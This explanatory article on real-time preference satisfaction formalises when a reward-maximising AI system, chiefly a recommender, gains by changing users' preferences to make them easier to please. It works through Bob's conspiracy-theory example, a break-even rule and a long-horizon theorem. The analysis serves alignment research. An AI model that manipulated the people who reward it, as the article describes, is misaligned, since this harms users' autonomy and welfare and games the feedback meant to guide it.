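# Real-time preference satisfaction and the incentive to make people easier to please

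## Background: agents that are rewarded by changeable people

Real-time preference satisfaction is an objective that rewards an artificial intelligence (AI) system at each moment for how well it gives a person what they want at that moment. A video site that counts every click as a success works roughly this way. But people's wants change, and some of a system's actions can change them. A system that adds up its reward over weeks or months may therefore do better by moving someone towards wants that are easier to satisfy than by serving the wants they started with. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have studied this problem mostly in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or articles a user sees.

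### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work is based on one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, an agent acts step by step, and each action affects both its immediate reward and the situation it faces next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

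The robot's *state* is its battery level, high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or to go back and recharge. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may stay low or it may run flat, and then someone has to rescue the robot. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, with plus one for every can and minus three for a rescue. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

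A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Whether that policy is good depends on the *horizon*, H, which is the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. As an invented example, suppose a period of searching brings in three cans, a period of waiting brings in one, and half of all searches on a low battery end in a rescue. If the battery is low and H = 1, the robot should wait, because waiting earns one, recharging earns nothing, and searching earns zero on average. If H = 2, it should recharge first, because recharging and then searching earns three, while waiting twice earns two.

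*Discounting* has a similar effect, but it reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γ to the power k. Over the same two steps, recharging first is now worth 3γ and waiting is worth 1 + γ, so recharging first is better only if γ is greater than one half. At γ = 0 the agent is "myopic" and considers only the immediate reward.

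Recharging brings no reward in itself and is useful only because it puts the world into a state from which reward is easier to get.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand. The agent tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher totals. The robot can learn to recharge without being told to, and a learning agent can also find a route to reward that its designers would have forbidden had they thought of it. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

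### From one reward function to many

In the standard reinforcement learning set-up, the reward function is fixed and the agent cannot change it. A robot that earns one point for each can it collects will always earn one point per can, whatever it does. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. A single fixed reward function also gives "the best policy" a definite meaning. Developers who train systems on human preferences have mostly kept this convention. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) observes that existing alignment methods represent a person's preferences by one static reward function and then train the system to maximise it.

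Once a person is the source of the reward, the convention holds only weakly. The system cannot set someone's approval to any value it likes, but it can influence that approval through what it shows them and what it leaves out. Preferences also change without the system's influence, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect the psychological evidence for this in *Constructive Alignment*. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are. People who plan to wait for the larger of two rewards often switch to the smaller, sooner one as it gets close. After making a choice, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran also argue that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity commitments to abstract values, and that these layers can conflict.

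Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to cover such changes and call the result a dynamic reward MDP. They add a *preference state*, θ, which stands for whatever in a person determines how they evaluate outcomes at a given time; θ_t is the preference state at step t. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the score that a person in preference state θ would assign to a step in which action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The transition function now gives the probabilities of both the next state of the world, s_{t+1}, and the next preference state, θ_{t+1}, given s_t, θ_t and the action a_t. Since these probabilities can depend on the action, the system can alter the person in the same sense that the robot can alter its battery.

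In their leading example, Alice asks her AI assistant, for health reasons, to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget all that and order her fast food. Ordering it scores low under the reward function Alice had at the start and high under the one she has now, and an MDP with a single reward function cannot represent both. In another version, the assistant causes the change in Alice's preferences. It was trained with a reward for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised that satisfaction more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up truly content, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

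Carroll and colleagues find that it does not help much to treat θ as part of the state, like the battery level, and keep a single reward function that depends on it. On one reading, this implicitly assumes that each moment should be evaluated by the person's preferences at that moment, which is the real-time objective. On the other, it leaves open which θ to use for the evaluation, which was the original question. They do prove that any dynamic reward MDP can be turned into an ordinary MDP once a designer has chosen how to score a whole history of states, preferences and actions, but the mathematics does not determine that choice.

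The symbol θ also covers more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues call it the person's cognitive state and allow it to include beliefs and emotions. This is because they take R_θ to be whatever the best available technique for learning rewards would produce when applied to the person in that state, and present techniques do not separate a taste from a mistaken belief, a bad mood or a full stomach. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another one, but it would be odd to call that a change of values. They doubt that such cases, or mere changes of belief, should generally count as reward change, but they keep the formalism neutral on the point. So a proof that a system gains by shifting θ could describe a system that cultivates a new taste, one that spreads a falsehood, or one that catches people when they are tired. The notation does not distinguish between these, although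 they are different wrongs, if they are wrongs at all.

### Wants, reports, engagement and welfare

Discussions of the subject often conflate what a person wants, what he reports, what he engages with and what is good for him, though these can differ. Consider a man watching videos late at night. In the model, he *wants* whatever R_θ ranks highly for him, perhaps a good documentary. His *reports* are the answers he gives when asked, such as survey responses or star ratings. His *engagement* is what he observably does, which may be to watch forty minutes of celebrity quarrels. It may be *good for him* to go to sleep. A recommender can record only his reports and his engagement. Its designers compute the reward from one or both and hope that maximizing it also gives him what he wants and what is good for him.

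People's reports are an imperfect guide to what they want because asking can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic experiments of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its results as survival rates rather than death rates. The wording and order of survey questions have similar effects.

Clicks have a different weakness, which is that a record of past clicks leaves out the interests that drive the next one. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, model a news recommender as an MDP. The state records the user's recent clicks by category and period, an action recommends an item or bundle of items, and the reward comes from clicks or likes. They then imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university, one because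 he is interested in politics and the other because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender's state is identical for both, yet the first student is much more likely to click on an article about national politics.

People also click on things they would rather not have clicked on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection, and a platform that tries to serve them but can observe only their engagement. In the model, some users have long sessions but get very little from them. Some changes to the platform steadily increase engagement until users abruptly quit. Higher engagement can accompany either happier or less happy users, depending on how the mix of content shifts.

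Field data point to such a gap on real platforms. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X on their personal values, using a standard scale of 19 values, and compared the posts in each user's algorithmic feed with those from accounts the user had chosen to follow. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values. The researchers' explanation is that people reply to what angers them, and the ranking treats a reply as a sign of interest. In experiments described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 and 250 participants set weights on the values they wanted to see in their feeds, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. These studies compare engagement with what users say they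 value, so they leave open how either relates to welfare. They also don't show that anyone's preferences changed, since a feed can exploit a person's temper for years without changing their values. Some users suspect that feeds do change people. A participant in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, remarked that users "are no longer themselves; they're literally their news feed".

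Welfare is the most contested of the four. Philosophers disagree about whether it is anything more than the satisfaction of wants, though public health practice often assumes that it is. Kanwal and Tran point out that health authorities consider it legitimate to change the preferences behind smoking, since addiction and misinformation helped to form them.

### Where the worry comes from

The claim that recommenders change people to earn more reward reached a wide public through *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell considers social media algorithms designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. He argues that such an algorithm does better by changing the user's preferences than by simply presenting items the user likes, because a more predictable user yields more clicks. In MDP terms, the user's mind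 is part of the environment, and the algorithm learns to modify that environment to increase its reward. Russell blames the results for a resurgence of fascism, among other things, and presents the case as a foretaste of what more capable machines might do with a badly chosen objective.

This conflates a claim about incentives with a claim about history. The first is that the policy with the highest reward includes changing users. The second is that the algorithms of the 2010s found that policy and carried it out on a scale that shifted politics. An argument from the algorithms' objective can support the first claim, but the second needs data. The second also seems considerably more doubtful, because it is much harder to steer a human mind than to show people what they already like.

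The formal work that followed dealt mainly with incentives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender whose designers measure it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users change and become easier to predict. The paper adds that the same can happen wherever human feedback enters training, since a system can improve its results by altering human preferences, "making them easier to satisfy". It also introduces terms that Russell's argument lacked. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if the learning algorithm would learn it given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the trained system engages in it. A present incentive can stay hidden for years until an engineer reveals it by changing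 the training method for an unrelated reason.

Kasirzadeh and Evans, who trace their question back to Russell, coined the term "user tampering" for when a recommender changes a user's opinions to increase later engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argued that training over long horizons gives recommenders a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy, and that designers should estimate the shifts a system would cause before they release it. Russell co-authored that paper and the 2024 one, which extended the analysis from recommenders to alignment methods in general. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran still complained that much of the alignment literature treats preferences as fixed targets.

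In this model, a system earns reward at each step from the person's evaluation at that step, and its actions can shift the person's preference state. The central question is under what conditions the policy with the highest total reward moves the person into a state that is easier to please, meaning one in which the system can earn more per step than it can from the person as they are. The robot recharged its battery because going without cans for a period led to better periods afterwards, and a system might change a person's preferences for the same reason. If so, a further question is whether the person, who ends up getting what they want, has lost anything, and by whose standard.

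## How momentary satisfaction becomes an objective

Carroll and colleagues write real-time reward as a sum with one term per step. The system looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

U_RT = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Each term is the score the person gives step t in preference state θ_t, their state when the system acts. The sum has H equally weighted terms, from t = 0 to t = H − 1. The system maximises an expected value because the same policy can lead to different histories by chance.

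The ordinary objective in reinforcement learning has the same form but uses a fixed R, without the subscript θ_t, so a system can increase its total reward only by changing what happens. With R_{θ_t}, the system can also increase the total by changing the preferences of the person who scores what happens. If an action at step t changes the person, the unchanged person scores that action and the changed person scores the steps after it. An unwelcome influence that works in one step therefore lowers the system's reward once but can raise it at every later step.

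### The case for letting each moment judge itself

The objective is based on the idea that a person's evaluation of a moment should count because they are the one living through it. For example, a cook who knows that a guest hated olives as a child but loves them now should serve the olives.

Psychology offers some support. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish *instant utility*, the pleasure or distress someone reports in the moment, from *remembered utility*, the person's later verdict on the whole episode. They propose measuring the total value of an episode by adding up its instant utilities over time, because memory is an unreliable guide to that total. In one study they describe, patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and rated the total pain afterwards. The later ratings had a correlation of 0.67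 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and in the final moments, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied widely. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what came before it, and this group remembered the whole procedure more favourably. A hospital that maximised remembered utility would therefore have a reason to prolong the examination, even though the extra minute added to the total discomfort.

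This is good evidence against trusting hindsight about pain, but it only partly supports real-time reward. Kahneman and colleagues restrict their theory to cases where someone has already judged that pleasure and pain are the right criterion. R_θ instead records how a person evaluates what the system does, and people approve of many things that hurt. The colonoscopy is also an easy case because a patient's dislike of pain hardly changes in twenty minutes. Kahneman and colleagues mention that people learn to like coffee and chili peppers, but their sum takes each moment's pleasure as given, whatever taste produced it, so it gives no guidance on whether someone else should produce that taste.

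### How a recommender acquires the objective

A recommender can optimise real-time reward even if its designers have no view about which moment's preferences should count. Suppose engineers give it one point per click and train it by reinforcement learning to maximise the total over H recommendations. They write the reward as R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), without a θ for the user's preferences. But the user clicks at step t on what appeals to him at step t, so the logged reward is R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and the total number of clicks is the sum of real-time rewards. The logs don't contain the clicks that last year's user would have made on today's items. The same is true if the engineers train on a simulated user fitted to the logs.

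The match is an idealisation, and Carroll and colleagues list what it requires. The user's history must reveal enough about θ for the system to tell preference states apart. Users in the same state must change in the same ways, and the training data must cover the states that the system will meet later. Where these conditions fail, the learned reward mixes evaluations from different people at different times. Carroll and colleagues expect that maximising this mixture would still create incentives to influence users, though ones that are much harder to analyse. Users also do not always want what they click on, so strictly speaking the recommender maximises momentary engagement, and it maximises momentary satisfaction only as far as the two coincide.

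How far ahead real recommenders optimise also matters. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues wrote that most deployed recommenders chose each item for its immediate effect, which corresponds to H = 1. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents a reinforcement learning framework for optimising whole sessions, describes switching an established platform from conventional training to reinforcement learning as costly and risky.

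A system that seems to consider one item at a time can in effect optimize for the long term. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by the watch time it expected over the session. Suppose a platform trains a model to predict such a long-term quantity for each candidate item, always shows the item with the highest prediction, retrains the model on the results and repeats. Each retraining estimates what follows under the current policy for choosing items, and choosing by the new predictions improves on that policy. Alternating between these two steps is a standard reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the procedure converges on the policy with the highest long-term total. They add that prediction errors, changing conditions and filters for variety may weaken the effect in practice.

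Platforms are also interested in long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed on several parts of its service. The rewards favour items that lead to deeper sessions and to new uses of the site beyond a user's established interests, and Pinterest balances them against immediate engagement when it ranks items. In online experiments, the rewards consistently improved engagement and retention, but those measures cannot show whether they also changed what users like.

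### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the objective with Bob, who starts in a preference state, θ_natural, where he dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can do nothing or show him conspiracy content. If it shows the content, at the next step he is in a second state, θ_influenced, where he is a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he is in θ_natural at the next step. Nothing else in the world changes.

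In θ_natural, Bob scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. In θ_influenced, he scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. He starts in θ_natural, so under constant influence he scores the first step at −100 and every later step at 100.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always influence | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 10 | −100 | Doing nothing |
| H = 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 | Doing nothing |
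| H = 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Influencing |
| H = 4 | 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 | −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 200 | Influencing |

Doing nothing earns 10H and constant influence earns 100H − 200, so influence earns more from H = 3 onwards. Mixed policies do no better. Starting the influence one step later replaces a score of 100 with a score of 10, and stopping it before the end immediately loses 100. Carroll and colleagues give the same threshold in their main text, a horizon greater than 2, but a table in their appendix lists influence as optimal at every horizon in this example. The table cannot be right with these rewards, because at H = 1 influence earns −100 and doing nothing earns 10.

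Bob is easier to please as a conspiracy theorist in the sense that the system can earn 100 a step from him instead of 10. But the real-time total of 100 at H = 3 combines one step evaluated in θ_natural with two evaluated in θ_influenced, and the two evaluations sharply disagree. In θ_natural, Bob would score all three steps at −300 altogether, because he would not want the content even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, whereas in θ_influenced he would score them at 300.

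Carroll and colleagues also apply Bob's exact rewards and transitions to a more pleasant case. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she does not want to be nudged. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Real-time reward again favours influence from H = 3. Many people would accept that influence for Diana but reject it for Bob, though some would call it paternalistic even for her. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, any rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat them alike. Real-time reward may well give the right answer for Diana, but the calculation does not include whatever makes that answer right.

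Treating θ as part of the state, like the robot's battery level, does not change the totals in the table or the optimal policy in Bob's case. The single reward function then has one entry for each combination of preference state and action, and those entries are the same four numbers: 10, −100, −100 and 100. Real-time reward is easy to express in this form because the state needs to include only the present θ, not the person's whole history.

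The rewriting loses some information, though. Bob in θ_natural assigns −100 to receiving conspiracy content as a conspiracy theorist, but the single function's only entry for that situation is 100. Scoring each step by θ_t rather than by the θ_{t+1} in which it ends also remains the designer's choice.

### What the sum takes for granted

Adding up Bob's scores makes sense only if satisfaction is additive over time and if scores from different preference states share a scale.

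*Additivity* means that each step contributes its own amount to the total, regardless of what comes before or after. If someone's daily scores rise from 1 to 7 over a week, reversing their order leaves the total at 28, though many people would prefer the week that gets better. The philosopher James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" view of well-being in 1986. Kahneman and colleagues derive their own sum from formal axioms. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) finds philosophical problems with two of these axioms: time neutrality, which gives every moment the same weight, and separability, which is roughly the idea that one can value part of an episode independently of the rest.

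The colonoscopy results do not settle whether an episode's value is the sum of its moments. They show that people's overall verdicts are not sums. Kahneman and colleagues regard this as an error, and point out that people agree duration matters once it is brought to their attention. Ignoring how long a pain lasted does look like a mistake, but caring about how an episode ends may be partly a mistake and partly a value. Carroll and colleagues accept additivity in all but one of the objectives they compare, and the exception still adds up each preference state's own scores. They note that a designer can avoid additivity by recording the whole history in the state and giving a single reward at the end, but the designer could then no longer claim to be scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment.

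*Comparability* is the more troublesome assumption in Bob's case. It means that a score of 100 in θ_influenced represents ten times as much as a score of 10 in θ_natural. Suppose we divide all his θ_influenced scores by ten, so that conspiracy content gets 10 and inaction gets −10. His preferences stay the same, but constant influence now yields −100 + 10(H − 1), which is 110 less than doing nothing at every horizon, so influencing Bob is never worthwhile. The case for turning him into a conspiracy theorist therefore depends on the ratio between the two scales, which neither set of preferences determines.

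There is some reason to believe in a common scale for bodily sensations. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral point, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", feels the same at different times even when different things produce it, and so gives a natural zero. They compare it with temperature. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a pail of warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Pain scales even seem to match across people. In the colonoscopy research, an observer's minute-by-minute estimates predicted how a group of patients later rated the procedure, with a correlation of 0.71. A natural zero is much less obvious for someone's opinion of conspiracy theories before and after he comes to believe them.

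Recommenders usually put a user's different preference states on a common scale by counting clicks. Each click is worth one point, whether it comes from mild curiosity or from a compulsion the user acquired last month. A preference state that produces twice as many clicks therefore counts for twice as much, whether or not the user is twice as satisfied.

Real-time reward gives each of a person's selves full weight during its own moments and no weight at any other time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues instead that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and anticipated future selves. This approach could give Bob in θ_natural a say about his later years, but it would still require putting the different selves' values on one scale. Carroll and colleagues also worry that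 a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans.

A defender of real-time reward can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it counts against the objective. If the numbers are correct, the defender says, then Bob really does gain 100 at each step from his new life, and the system ought to influence him. The apparent counterexample would then be a good outcome that outsiders find distasteful.

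Carroll and colleagues reply that this takes both assumptions for granted and requires very accurate measurement. Bob's numbers are what he might plausibly say if asked, in each preference state, to value each possible step. To conclude that influencing him is right, one would have to trust those numbers enough to compare them across the change in his preferences, even though moods and mistakes may have affected them.

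A low enough initial score from Bob would prevent the influence. One might argue that he should give one, since someone who truly did not want to become a conspiracy theorist would object more strongly the longer he would remain one. At H = 4, the score would have to be below −260, since the three later steps bring in 300 and doing nothing earns 40. At H = 10, it would have to be below −800. But Bob would then be choosing his score to defeat his later self, who can do the same. Suppose Bob in θ_natural lowers his score to −300 at H = 4. Influence then earns 0 and loses to inaction. If Bob in θ_influenced raises his score from 100 to 120, influence earns 60 and wins again. The first Bob can answer with −400, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, where people misreport their preferences to swing the result.

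The argument works against anyone who wants the scores to express Bob's considered verdict on his own future, because no stable pair of numbers could express both of his verdicts. It is weaker against a defender who thinks the scores measure something like pleasure, which Bob cannot increase at will. That defender can keep real-time reward, but must then accept Bob's conversion whenever it makes him feel better, and must explain why clicks or ratings would measure that feeling. The problem also comes partly from the formalism. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that R_θ cannot directly express a wish not to be changed, so Bob's initial −100 has to represent both his dislike of a particular video and his horror at what he might become.

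### When every preference state disagrees

Bob's preferences in his two states are opposed, so any policy must go against one set of them. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case without this conflict in which maximizing real-time reward still leads to influence. The person starts in θ_0. Inaction leads to θ_0 at the next step, and influence leads to a second state, θ_Δ. In θ_0 the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In θ_Δ they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. By either state's scores, inaction is better by 5 points at every step, so the best policy is never to influence the person.

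The system nevertheless gains by influencing. Each act of influence lowers the current score by 5 points but puts the person in θ_Δ at the next step, where every score is 20 points higher. Influencing is therefore worthwhile at every step except the last, because no step follows it. The table compares the two policies at H = 3.

| Policy | Real-time total | All steps scored by θ_0 | All steps scored by θ_Δ |
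|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing, nothing | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Influence, influence, nothing | 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 | 5 | 65 |

The second policy is worse by 10 under each preference state, yet it triples the real-time total. The effect starts at H = 2, where influencing first and then doing nothing yields 25, compared with 10 for doing nothing throughout.

This case is harder to defend than Bob's, because the defender can no longer point to a later self who is glad of the change. The defender has to say that life in θ_Δ is better by 20 points a step and that the person, in both states, is wrong to prefer inaction. A treatment that lifted someone's mood but that they always declined might be a similar case. Carroll and colleagues consider and reject the view that the system should move the person to the higher scores. They argue that if all of a person's preference states agree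 about what the system should do, it should respect that judgement, including on whether the higher scores are worth having.

The example also shows that the incentive to influence the person depends on treating scores in θ_0 and θ_Δ as comparable. If we subtract 20 from both scores in θ_Δ, they become 5 and 0, the same as in θ_0. The person's preference between the two actions is the same in both cases, so the whole incentive came from the 20 points.

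## When changing the person pays better than serving them

### The inaction baseline

A boy who loved prank videos at twelve may lose interest by fifteen for reasons unrelated to his video app. To say that a system influenced someone, we need an account of how that person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues get one by assuming that the system has an action that amounts to doing nothing, and they write π_noop for the policy that always takes this action.

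Any policy, together with a starting point, gives a probability to each possible sequence of preference states ξ = (θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}). The *inaction baseline* is the distribution over these sequences under π_noop. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop).

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under that objective influences the person in this sense.

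Bob's case is simple because it involves no chance, and under inaction he stays in θ_natural throughout. At H = 2, doing nothing earns the most, so there is no influence incentive. At H = 3, the only optimal policy moves him from θ_natural to θ_influenced and keeps him there, so there is an influence incentive. The word "every" matters when policies tie. If inaction earned as much as conversion, the system could earn the maximum while leaving Bob alone, and the objective would create no incentive.

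The definition is broad. A language tutor who gives pupils a taste for Italian films influences them, and so does an app that keeps the boy hooked on prank videos at fifteen, even though his preferences stay the same. Side effects count too. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that earns reward only for acting as randomly as possible. If its random actions shift people's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the system would earn just as much if nobody changed. They chose the broad definition because they doubt that accidental changes are reliably harmless. An influence incentive therefore does not by itself show that the system earns more by changing people. Showing that requires comparing its reward with and without the change.

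The definition is too narrow in one respect. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess-playing agent that learns from a coin flip what will earn it a point. On heads it plays White and earns the point if White wins; on tails it plays Black and earns the point if Black wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two rewards but not the colours. It then earns the point if its opponent wins, so it can lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning. The swap leaves the probability of being rewarded for a White victory at one half, so the definition does not cover it.

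The same could happen to a person. Suppose a man will take up either football or opera, with equal probability, depending on which friends he makes. A system arranges things so that he takes up opera if he would have taken up football, and football if he would have taken up opera. The distribution over his preference states is the same as if the system had done nothing, so by the definition the system has not influenced him, even though it reversed the outcome in both cases.

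It can also be hard to define inaction for a recommender, because it has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, because a recommender that ranks by upvotes would serve it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Inaction could also mean showing posts in order of publication, or not having the app at all. The choice determines which policies count as influence, but it doesn't change which policy earns the most.

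### The break-even rule

A system can gain from changing someone only if it can change them. Carroll and colleagues call a person's preferences uninfluenceable if every policy leads to the inaction baseline, in which case no objective creates an influence incentive. The system also needs enough time. If a particular change takes at least twenty steps, a system that trains on ten-step interactions cannot carry it out during training, however large the reward would be.

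The system must also be able to reach a preference state in which it gets more reward per step, meaning that at least one policy has some chance of leading there. In a variant of Bob's case, Bob scores everything at −100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. The system can still convert him in a single step, but doing so doesn't increase its total reward at any horizon.

If a better-paying state is within reach, the remaining question is whether the gain repays the cost of getting there. Suppose the system earns b per step from the person as they are. Influence takes k steps, and in each of them the system earns c less than b. Afterwards it earns g more than b at every step up to the horizon. Over H steps, with H greater than k, influence earns

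Hb − kc + (H − k)g,

while leaving the person alone earns Hb. Influence therefore earns more when (H − k)g > kc, which rearranges to

H > k(1 + c/g).

The present reward b no longer appears in the rule, which depends on how long the change takes and how large the loss per step is compared with the later gain. In Bob's case k = 1. The first step earns −100 instead of 10, so c = 110, and each later step earns 100 instead of 10, so g = 90. The rule gives H > 1 + 110/90, or about 2.2, so the smallest whole-number H is 3, which matches the earlier table of his totals.

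Discounting can cancel the gain even if the interaction never ends. With k = 1, the system loses c at once and gains g at every later step. The discounted gains are worth g(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = gγ/(1 − γ), and they exceed c when

γ > c/(c + g).

For Bob the threshold is γ = 110/200 = 0.55. At that value, constant influence and constant inaction are both worth about 22.2, so there is no influence incentive. The two thresholds are closely related, because 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead a discounting system effectively looks, is about 2.2 at γ = 0.55.

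When influence takes k steps, the same calculation gives the condition γ^k > c/(c + g). In the next table, Bob's loss and gain per step stay the same, but influencing him takes more steps.

| Steps of influence (k) | Shortest horizon at which it pays, without discounting | Discount factor above which it pays, without an end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 45 | 0.97 |

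Influence is harder to justify with both a finite horizon and discounting than with either alone. At γ = 0.6, the system should convert Bob if the interaction is endless. If it lasts four steps, the discounted gains are about 106, less than the 110 lost by converting him. With a fifth step, the gains rise to about 118, which exceeds the loss.

Bob's case probably overstates what a recommender usually gives up to influence someone, since he loathes the content that changes him. If a person finds the influence no worse than the alternatives, c = 0 and the rule reduces to H > k, so a single step of gain is enough. If they enjoy it more than anything else on offer, c is negative and the system has no loss to recover. It would show them that content even at H = 1 because it pleases them now, and any later gains would be extra.

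The rule assumes that the gain is constant and lasts to the end. Suppose instead that the person drifts back to their old preferences after m profitable steps. One round of influence then produces a net gain only if mg > kc, however long the horizon is. With Bob's numbers, a conversion that wore off after one step would lose 20, and one that lasted two steps would gain 70.

It also assumes that c and g are on the same scale. If we divide Bob's scores as a conspiracy theorist by ten, as before, g becomes 0, and no horizon is long enough for changing him to yield more than serving him.

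### A theorem about long horizons

Real rewards vary from step to step, and a system may have to create particular circumstances before it can influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result that covers such cases when there are only two preference states, θ_0 and θ_Δ. The world is deterministic and has finitely many states. The person starts in θ_0 and moves to θ_Δ only if the system takes a certain influence action in a certain world state, which the system can reach. Once in θ_Δ, the person never returns to θ_0.

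Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited number of steps, when the system follows policy π from world state s and preference state θ. Let s_0 be the world state at the start and s′ the one just after the influence action. The theorem's condition is that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ_Δ) − max r̄(π_0, s_0, θ_0) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π_0 that never take the influence action. In words, the system can earn more per step in the long run from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one. If this holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

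The proof constructs a policy that does better than leaving the person alone. The system takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, takes the influence action, and then follows a deterministic version of π that earns at least as much. Because the world is finite and deterministic, the system eventually repeats a situation and then loops, so its average reward converges. The steps before the influence may earn very low rewards, but there are finitely many of them, so their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The constructed policy therefore has the same long-run average as π has after the influence. Over a long enough horizon, its total reward exceeds that of any policy that leaves the person alone by more than ε per step.

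The proof still needs one horizon that works against all such policies at once. Carroll and colleagues take the largest of the horizons needed against each policy, on the ground that a finite problem has finitely many policies. This is true only of policies that don't depend on the time, and an optimal policy for a fixed horizon may behave differently near the end. The gap is easy to close because any path through a finite world consists of loops plus a remainder of limited length. A time-dependent policy can therefore outperform the best loop by at most a fixed amount, which the growing lead eventually exceeds.

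The result depends on each assumption. Because nothing is left to chance, an attempt at influence always succeeds. If the first attempt to convert Bob instead had a probability q of making him leave the platform for good, after which the system would get nothing from him, the long-run average would be 100(1 − q) per step with influence and 10 without it. With q above 0.9, influence would be the worse choice over any horizon, because Bob's departure would be as permanent as his conversion.

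If nobody returns from θ_Δ, as the theorem assumes, the system has to give up reward only once to influence a person. Bob reverts to θ_natural as soon as the system does nothing, so the theorem does not strictly apply to him. Influence still yields more reward in his case because the system gives up nothing to keep him converted, since he wants the content that keeps him that way. If the system has to give up reward again after each relapse, the reward has to be averaged over whole rounds of influence and relapse, and the condition mg > kc applies again.

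When influence earns a strictly higher average reward, its advantage grows with the horizon until it exceeds any fixed loss of reward. If the averages are equal, whether influence is optimal can depend on details unrelated to the person. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where influence earns 1 at every step. Without influence, the system earns a small amount at the first step, say 0.5, and then alternates between 2 and 0. Both averages are 1. The totals for H = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with influence and 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5 without it, and the pattern continues, so influence is optimal at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. They consider the case contrived, but it shows why the average reward from influence must be strictly higher.

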